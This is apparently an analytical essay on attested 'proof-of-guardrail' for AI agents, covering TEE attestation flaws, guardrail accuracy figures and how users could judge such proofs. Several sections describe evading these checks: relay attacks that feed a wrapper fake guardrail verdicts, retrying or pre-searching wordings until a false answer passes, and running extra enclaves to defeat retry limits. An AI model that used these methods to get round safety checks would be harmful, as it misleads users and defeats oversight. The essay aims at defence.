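An attestation document can be genuine and still come from a different machine than the one the user is connected to. To prevent this, many services attest while the encrypted connection is being set up, and include something in the document that ties it to that connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses ProVerif, a tool that analyzes security protocols mathematically, to examine seven ways of doing this, and proves all of them insecure. In what the paper calls a relay attack, the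 user's software accepts evidence from one machine while connected to another.

The random number that Meta added after the audit is one of the seven. The affected products include Meta's AI, which SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies as WhatsApp's Private Processing. Sardar and colleagues also list Cocos AI, Contrast from Edgeless Systems, and a project adopted by the attestation group of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. Cocos AI published a security advisory in March 2026. In July, Edgeless Systems published its own advisory, the company Privasys acknowledged the problem in its software, and the consortium project archived its code. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in the public vulnerability database.

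*RATS Security Considerations* (IETF, 2026) describes diversion attacks, in which an attacker obtains the attestation key of a protected machine anywhere in the world, then redirects a connection meant for a particular provider to that machine. The evidence looks valid because the user's software checks what kind of machine it has reached but not whose it is. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports such attacks on an Intel protocol and a draft standard.

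Researchers disagree about whether relay attacks require physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that an attacker would need physical access to obtain the necessary secrets if the service puts its own certificate in the document and certain assumptions hold. Sardar and colleagues say the attacks work without physical access. The NEAR AI breach makes *TEE Anchor*'s claim harder to accept, because an attacker who can run code inside a protected machine may be able to steal its secrets without touching the hardware.

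Proof-of-guardrail is less exposed to these attacks than private inference. Its document contains a hash of the response, so an attacker who redirects the user's connection still has no valid proof for an answer the wrapper never handled. However, the user might still send a private question to the wrong machine.

The risk is greater inside the service. If the wrapper calls Llama Guard on a separate GPU machine, ALICE controls the network between them. A relay attack could then make the wrapper check the genuine GPU machine but receive its verdicts from a fake one. The user would see nothing unusual in their document. Running the wrapper and the safety model in the same protected machine would avoid this connection.

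If the two must be separate, Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection is complete, when the evidence can depend on a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. Trail of Bits also recommends deriving the attested value from the whole exchange that sets up the connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which could make the remedy easier to adopt because it adds attestation tied to the current connection without changing the application or its encryption library.

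### Who holds the machine

*TEE.fail* showed that people with physical access to a server can cheaply break Intel's and AMD's protections, and both companies consider such attacks out of scope. Attestation is therefore more trustworthy when a cloud host, rather than the developer, keeps the machine. In the proof-of-guardrail prototype, AWS keeps the server and the developer, ALICE, only rents it. AWS has little reason to risk its reputation by helping one customer fake a fact-check.

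If ALICE instead bought a server with Intel TDX and kept it in its own office, the user might receive an equally convincing document, signed through a certificate chain leading to Intel, from a machine that ALICE could physically open. The signature on an AWS Nitro document at least identifies AWS as the host, but with Intel or AMD hardware, the user needs separate evidence of where the machine is.

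Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, observes that companies renting from a large cloud provider can rely on a contract and sue the provider. ALICE's users usually have no such contract, but they could still insist on a list of approved processors in known data centers. An organization other than ALICE should vouch for those machines. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization vouch for its own machines, and Meta now publishes the identities of its authorized hosts in outside logs.

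### What audits and bounties catch

The WhatsApp review found serious problems before users were at risk, but twelve weeks of professional auditing did not uncover the relay attack. Attested AI services often get even less scrutiny. Miller writes that the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice has had one professional audit, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, the framework all three use to deploy programs in TEEs. Some companies do commission audits. Cure53 (2026), for example, reviewed ExpressVPN's attested AI service in March.

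Volunteers have filled part of the gap. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed dozens of the company's program images, every one since July. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September that NEAR AI's proxy was their only protection from outside requests. It did not find the bug in the proxy or realize that one of the functions could run code.

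Volunteers were less successful with Venice's encryption. The key that determines who can read an answer travels outside the encrypted part of the message, so an insider at Venice could substitute another key. A researcher known as KTibow reported this flaw in November. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed it, including one by Miller and two by Bednar.

These cases suggest that a guardrail needs continuing review and that something must make developers act on the findings. When teemoon noted the missing password, nothing forced NEAR AI to add one. If an app accepted only images that reviewers had approved, and reviewers withheld approval while a serious question was open, ALICE would have to fix the problem or lose its proofs. Reviewers could then also block updates, so users might want to accept approval from any two of several independent groups.

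A bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, could attract more help. Miller knows of no private inference provider whose bounty program covers this software. Guardrail proofs suit a bounty because the task is easy to define. Entrants would have to produce a valid document for an answer that the declared guardrail did not check. They could run the public wrapper on a rented server with their own secret agent, putting them in the same position as a dishonest developer. The prize would have to be large enough to compete with the flaw's value to such a developer.

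Public logs help mainly after something has gone wrong. If they keep attestation documents and code changes, investigators can work out which program ran on a given day. If someone finds a flaw in ALICE's wrapper, users can see which of their old answers came from the flawed version. But a log does not make the program it records secure. Attackers broke into both NEAR AI and Phala, although *Is private inference real yet?* gave NEAR AI a better grade, partly because NEAR AI recorded its configuration changes on a public blockchain.

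### Smaller programs and mathematical proofs

Running less code in the enclave leaves fewer places for errors. The flaw at NEAR AI was in a function for updating a model's weights, which a guardrail with a fixed safety model doesn't need. In the image that Jin and colleagues built, a bug in the agent software or the operating system might let someone forge a proof even if the guardrail's own code was correct.

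Moving the agent to a separate machine would shrink the trusted program, leaving only the guardrail and the attestation code in the enclave. The enclave would also hold the passwords for the agent's tools, so the agent could use the tools only through the guardrail. This would not work for tools that ALICE could also reach with another password, because the agent could bypass the guardrail.

A mathematical proof can show that a small enough program behaves as specified. Testing and audits examine some of the ways a program can run, whereas the proof covers all of them, provided its assumptions about the hardware and other components are correct. In December 2026, Kang announced Confine, a pair of prototypes for private inference.

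The first, Verity, runs Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its proofs establish that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it goes back through the requesting user's encrypted channel. Language models store intermediate results while they write, so a faulty program could let one user's leftover data influence the next user's answer. In a guardrail, the same fault could let an earlier conversation change the verdict on a later one.

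The second prototype, Bastion, uses an existing program, llama2.c, without modifying it. Kang's group and Intrinsic Technologies proved that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private channel. This limits where the user's data can go but does not show that the model's answer is correct.

These systems are still small. Verity's model has less than a tenth as many parameters as Llama Guard 3. Bastion's proof covers any weights in the format of Llama-2-7B, which is nearly as large as Llama Guard 3, but llama2.c is a very simple program that runs on a CPU. Commercial services use far larger programs, such as SGLang, that have many features and support GPUs. Neither prototype comes close to verifying a program of that kind.

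A guardrail proof may not require verifying a whole inference engine. The most important property to prove is that the wrapper requests a signed document for a text only if the guardrail has approved that same text. The code that enforces this could be a few hundred lines long and would treat the safety model as a component that returns "safe" or "unsafe". Verifying that code should be much easier than verifying the engine, although nobody has yet done it for proof-of-guardrail. The result would hold only if the rest of the enclave could not tamper with the verified code, so OpenClaw would have to run on another machine or behind a hardware barrier like Omega's.

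## What a valid proof does and does not say about safety

If ALICE's proof passes every check, and the hardware, the wrapper and the outside services all worked as declared, the user knows that the guardrail examined this answer and approved it. How strongly that approval indicates a safe answer depends on how often the guardrail approves bad answers, and on whether ALICE was trying to get a bad answer approved.

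### What an approval is worth

Jin and colleagues report the accuracy of both guardrails in their experiments. Precision is the share of items given a label that deserve it, recall is the share of items deserving the label that get it, and F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean.

| Guardrail | Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
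| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Loki | Non-factual | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Loki | Factual | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Llama Guard 3 found 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. The table does not state how many items were unsafe, but the figures imply it. If u is the unsafe share, Llama Guard correctly flags 0.54u and wrongly flags 0.11(1 − u), so

0.54u / (0.54u + 0.11(1 − u)) = 0.59

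which gives u ≈ 0.227. Out of 1,000 items, about 227 are unsafe, and Llama Guard catches 123 of them and misses 104. It also passes 688 of the 773 safe items. Of the 792 items that pass, about 13% are unsafe, compared with 23% before the check.

Most services probably produce far fewer unsafe answers than that. If only 1% are unsafe, then out of every 1,000 answers, Llama Guard passes 881 safe ones and 4.6 of the ten unsafe ones, so about 0.5% of what passes is unsafe. It also blocks 109 safe answers while stopping five or six unsafe ones. A filter that approved everything would be right 99% of the time, compared with only 89% for Llama Guard. For this reason, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against judging a safety predictor by accuracy alone.

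Both results follow from the same rule. An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is unsafe by

(share of unsafe items that pass) / (share of safe items that pass) = 0.46 / 0.89 ≈ 0.52

Llama Guard's approval therefore roughly halves the odds that a response is unsafe, whatever they were before, so a user who had good reason to distrust ALICE should still distrust it afterwards.

Loki's approval is stronger evidence, multiplying the odds that an item is false by 0.19 / 0.61, or about 0.31. But more than half of the items in that test were false, so 26% of the items Loki approved were still false. Loki also rejected 39% of the true items. If ALICE withheld everything that Loki rejected, its users would lose those true answers, and ALICE would have an honest reason to loosen the rule. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for Taiwan, reports from deployment that false alarms can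 substantially worsen the user's experience and raise maintenance costs.

### How newer guardrails perform

These rates come from one test set for each guardrail, and Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024. Its results vary widely between tests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3 at 80% recall and 95% precision on XSTest, another set of prompts.

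Newer guardrails do better. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including general models prompted to judge a text. The best output filters caught 94–96% of harmful replies. One of them, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, caught 95.8% and wrongly flagged none of the 300 harmless replies. Llama Guard 4, the successor to the model in the prototype, caught 82%. These rates are for clear-cut cases, because the test excluded borderline content.

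*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrails on responses from models that reason before answering. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, a 2026 model, did best on final responses, missing 10.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 14.8% of the safe ones. Its F1 was 86%, compared with 66% for Llama Guard 3.

In the widest comparison, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) ran 35 guardrails on 19 groups of tests. The median guardrail missed 22% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 23% of harmless ones. On ToxicChat, the dataset that Jin and colleagues used for Llama Guard, the highest F1 among the 15 models reported in detail was 0.61. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.30, far below the 0.56 that Jin and colleagues measured. A difference in the share of unsafe items may explain part of the gap, because F1 falls when unsafe items are rarer, even if the guardrail treats each item the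 same way. In the example with 1% unsafe answers, Llama Guard's F1 would be 0.09.

None of this has much bearing on ALICE's stock tip. Waibl and colleagues did not check whether the harmful replies in their dataset were factually correct, because they consider that outside a content filter's scope. A financial assistant needs a fact-checker, so Loki's figures are more relevant.

### Trying again until an answer passes

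The rates above apply to a developer who sends each answer to the guardrail once and accepts the verdict. A hostile ALICE could instead generate several misleading answers and show the user only one that passed. If the guardrail misses each unsafe answer with probability 0.46, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of n passes is

1 − 0.54ⁿ

For five tries, this is 95%, and on average ALICE would need only about two. The user would receive a genuine proof and would not see the rejected answers. Studying the answers ALICE releases might not expose the practice either. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which examines how companies explain automated decisions, finds that a provider can report only its favorable runs without standing out statistically.

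The table repeats the calculation for other guardrails. The third column shows how an approval changes the odds of a bad answer when the developer is not selecting.

| Guardrail and test | Missed / false alarms | Odds after approval | One of five bad answers passes | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Jin and colleagues | 46% / 11% | × 0.52 | 95% | 5 |
| Loki, Jin and colleagues | 19% / 39% | × 0.31 | 65% | 15 |
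| Llama Guard 4, Waibl and colleagues | 18% / 3% | × 0.18 | 62% | 16 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, Wu and colleagues | 11% / 15% | × 0.12 | 43% | 27 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, Waibl and colleagues | 4% / 0% | × 0.04 | 19% | 70 |

Real tries are not independent, since five rewordings of the same false claim will often pass or fail together, and some claims may never pass. But ALICE can run its own copy of the public guardrail to see which wordings pass. Attackers who adapt to a particular guardrail generally do better than chance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the effectiveness of safeguards against real-world attacks as uncertain.

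The cost of repeated checks will not stop ALICE. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard cost about nine cents per 1,000 replies when checking them one at a time, so 70 checks would cost less than a cent. Waiting time matters more. At the speeds Jin and colleagues measured in the enclave, five tries with Llama Guard would take about 17 seconds, and 15 tries with Loki would take nearly six minutes. ALICE could shorten the wait by running the tries in parallel.

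The wrapper could limit the number of tries per question and then show an error message. With Llama Guard's rates, a limit of two would reduce ALICE's chance of success from 95% to 71%, and a limit of one would reduce it to 46%. But an honest developer needs retries too. With one try, Llama Guard would block 11% of safe answers, and a second independent try would reduce this to about 1%. For Loki, the figures are 39% and 15%. A strict limit is therefore practical only when the guardrail rarely raises false alarms.

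A limit is also hard to enforce, because the wrapper needs a count of earlier tries. A Nitro enclave has no permanent storage, so the wrapper would have to keep the count elsewhere. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that an enclave with saved state must defend against a host that restores an older version. Without that defense, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), an agent may appear correctly attested while working from stale data. ALICE could also start ten copies of the enclave, each with its own count.

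To prevent retries, the wrapper could record the user's nonce in an independent public log before it starts, and refuse any nonce already there. This would add a network call to every answer, and the service would stop whenever the log was down. It would also prevent retries only on live questions. ALICE knows that users will ask whether to buy its stock, so it can find an answer that passes in advance and put it in the secret prompt, after which it needs only one try. A secret guardrail would slow this preparation but not prevent it.

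### Misleading badges

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the proof as proof of safety, but their company, Sahara AI, is less careful in its publicity. It headlined its blog post "Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe. Now You Can Verify It", and described the added delay as manageable in return for "verifiable safety". Readers who stop at the headline will miss the company's later explanation that a guardrail can run and still fail, and its warning that confusing a guardrail that ran with one that worked would create false confidence.

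The mock-up on Jin and colleagues' project page has a similar problem. The guarded assistant still carries the badges "Safety-first AI" and "Neutral & unbiased", with the line "Guardrail attested" under its answer. Of these three labels, the proof supports only the last. It shows that the public program instructed the agent to give balanced information, but not that the agent did so.

Even "Guardrail attested" could mislead, because it does not identify the guardrail. ALICE could run a real hate-speech filter on its stock tips and display the same words. A better label would give the guardrail's name, version, verdict and error rate. For example, it could include the text "Loki rated no claim in this answer false. In tests, it missed about one false item in five." A badge that implies more than the proof supports could be a deceptive claim under consumer-protection law.

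### Why the proof is still useful

If a developer is not trying to evade the guardrail, the guardrail's test results are a reasonable guide to how much assurance a proof provides. If 1% of the developer's answers are unsafe and the filter performs as well as Qwen3Guard did in BELLS-O, about 0.4 of every 1,000 answers will be unsafe and get through, instead of 10. Users can count on this reduction only if they can tell that the filter ran.

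The proof also makes deliberate deception harder. Sahara AI lists three tricks that the proof prevents: skipping the guardrail, swapping it for a weaker one, and advertising one that does not exist. The company calls these the easiest and most common ways that safety breaks down in production. It gives no evidence that they are the most common, but they are certainly easier than getting false claims past a working fact-checker. ALICE may also have to find a new way past the fact-checker each time the guardrail changes.

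Jin and colleagues expect AI coding tools to bring in many more small developers, most of them unknown to users and some of them malicious. They argue that in such a market, an honest developer can use proofs to win users and business partners, and users can compare agents by what their developers can prove.

A proof helps users tell honest developers from dishonest ones only if it costs the dishonest ones more. Both pay for the same server, but a dishonest developer must also get past the guardrail. If that takes two tries on average, the extra cost is negligible, and dishonest developers will soon display the same badge as everyone else. A more accurate guardrail raises that extra cost. The proof's value to honest developers therefore depends on which guardrails users accept.

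### Approved lists of guardrails

Jin and colleagues leave it to the community to decide which public guardrails and wrappers users should accept, based on research, shared benchmarks and the results of attempts to break them. Most users would rely on that judgment instead of studying the code.

Users must also trust the third party that keeps the list, but its job is much easier than that of an auditor who must watch live traffic, because it examines each public version only once. Users can also choose between competing lists. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that an audit tied to a hash of the code also covers every attested output of that code, so an app could apply the list automatically.

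Companies that sell guardrails should not be the only ones deciding how good a guardrail must be. Waibl and colleagues note that one existing ranking, the AI Guardrails Index, is published by a vendor whose own products lead most of its categories. Oblakov and colleagues disclose a milder case, in which their own guardrail came third of 35 across all 19 groups of tests but fifth without the three groups they had written themselves. Independent researchers such as the BELLS-O team can supply measurements, but somebody still has to decide what miss rate is acceptable for a homework helper or a stockbroker. The makers of chat apps and agent marketplaces seem best placed to set these thresholds, since they can enforce them in software.

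An entry on the list also has to specify more than a model's name. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and if the wrapper lets such texts through, the detection rate for harmful replies falls from 95.8% to 88.8%. *Shieldstral* (2026) receives its policy as a yes-or-no question each time it runs, so ALICE could use the approved model but ask only whether each stock tip promotes violence. Each entry should therefore be the measurement of a complete wrapper, with its settings and policy text fixed.

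Approvals need an expiry date because guardrails can become unavailable quickly. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) lists the guardrail's release date as June 2, 2026. According to OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, no provider on the platform has served it since November 30. A developer who called it through OpenRouter would have had to host the model or switch to another, and either change would require a new wrapper and approval.

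If a version has a bug that lets developers forge proofs, its approval should end immediately, even if honest developers have no valid proofs for a few days. If a better guardrail comes out, several months' notice before approval of the old one ends would be fairer. The app should mark an old proof as "approved at the time, since withdrawn" and give the reason, because a weakness in the guardrail does not mean the developer cheated.

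A guardrail sometimes needs a new test even when its own code hasn't changed. Some guardrails are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity, so updating that model can change their error rates. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts such a guardrail as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. Whoever maintains a list of approved guardrails could use the same threshold for suspending approval.

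High scores on public benchmarks are weak grounds for approving a guardrail, because its developers may have trained it on the same or similar examples. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public benchmarks and 33.8% on new prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 fell from a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data to zero on an unseen one. List keepers therefore need private tests and must replace them as they leak.

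Those tests must include harmless text as well as attacks, because a filter that blocked everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. Oblakov and colleagues' guardrail wrongly flagged 4% of the safe replies in a test set they had used during development, but 56% in a small set they had held back. The tests should also match the service's subject, so tests of a guardrail for ALICE's assistant would need to include false claims about investments.

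Neither BELLS-O nor the comparison by Oblakov and colleagues covers the case of a developer who searches for wordings that a particular guardrail will pass. A list's maintainers could measure how hard that search is by giving testers a copy of the guardrail and a false claim, such as ALICE's tenfold returns, and publishing how many tries the testers needed to get the claim approved.
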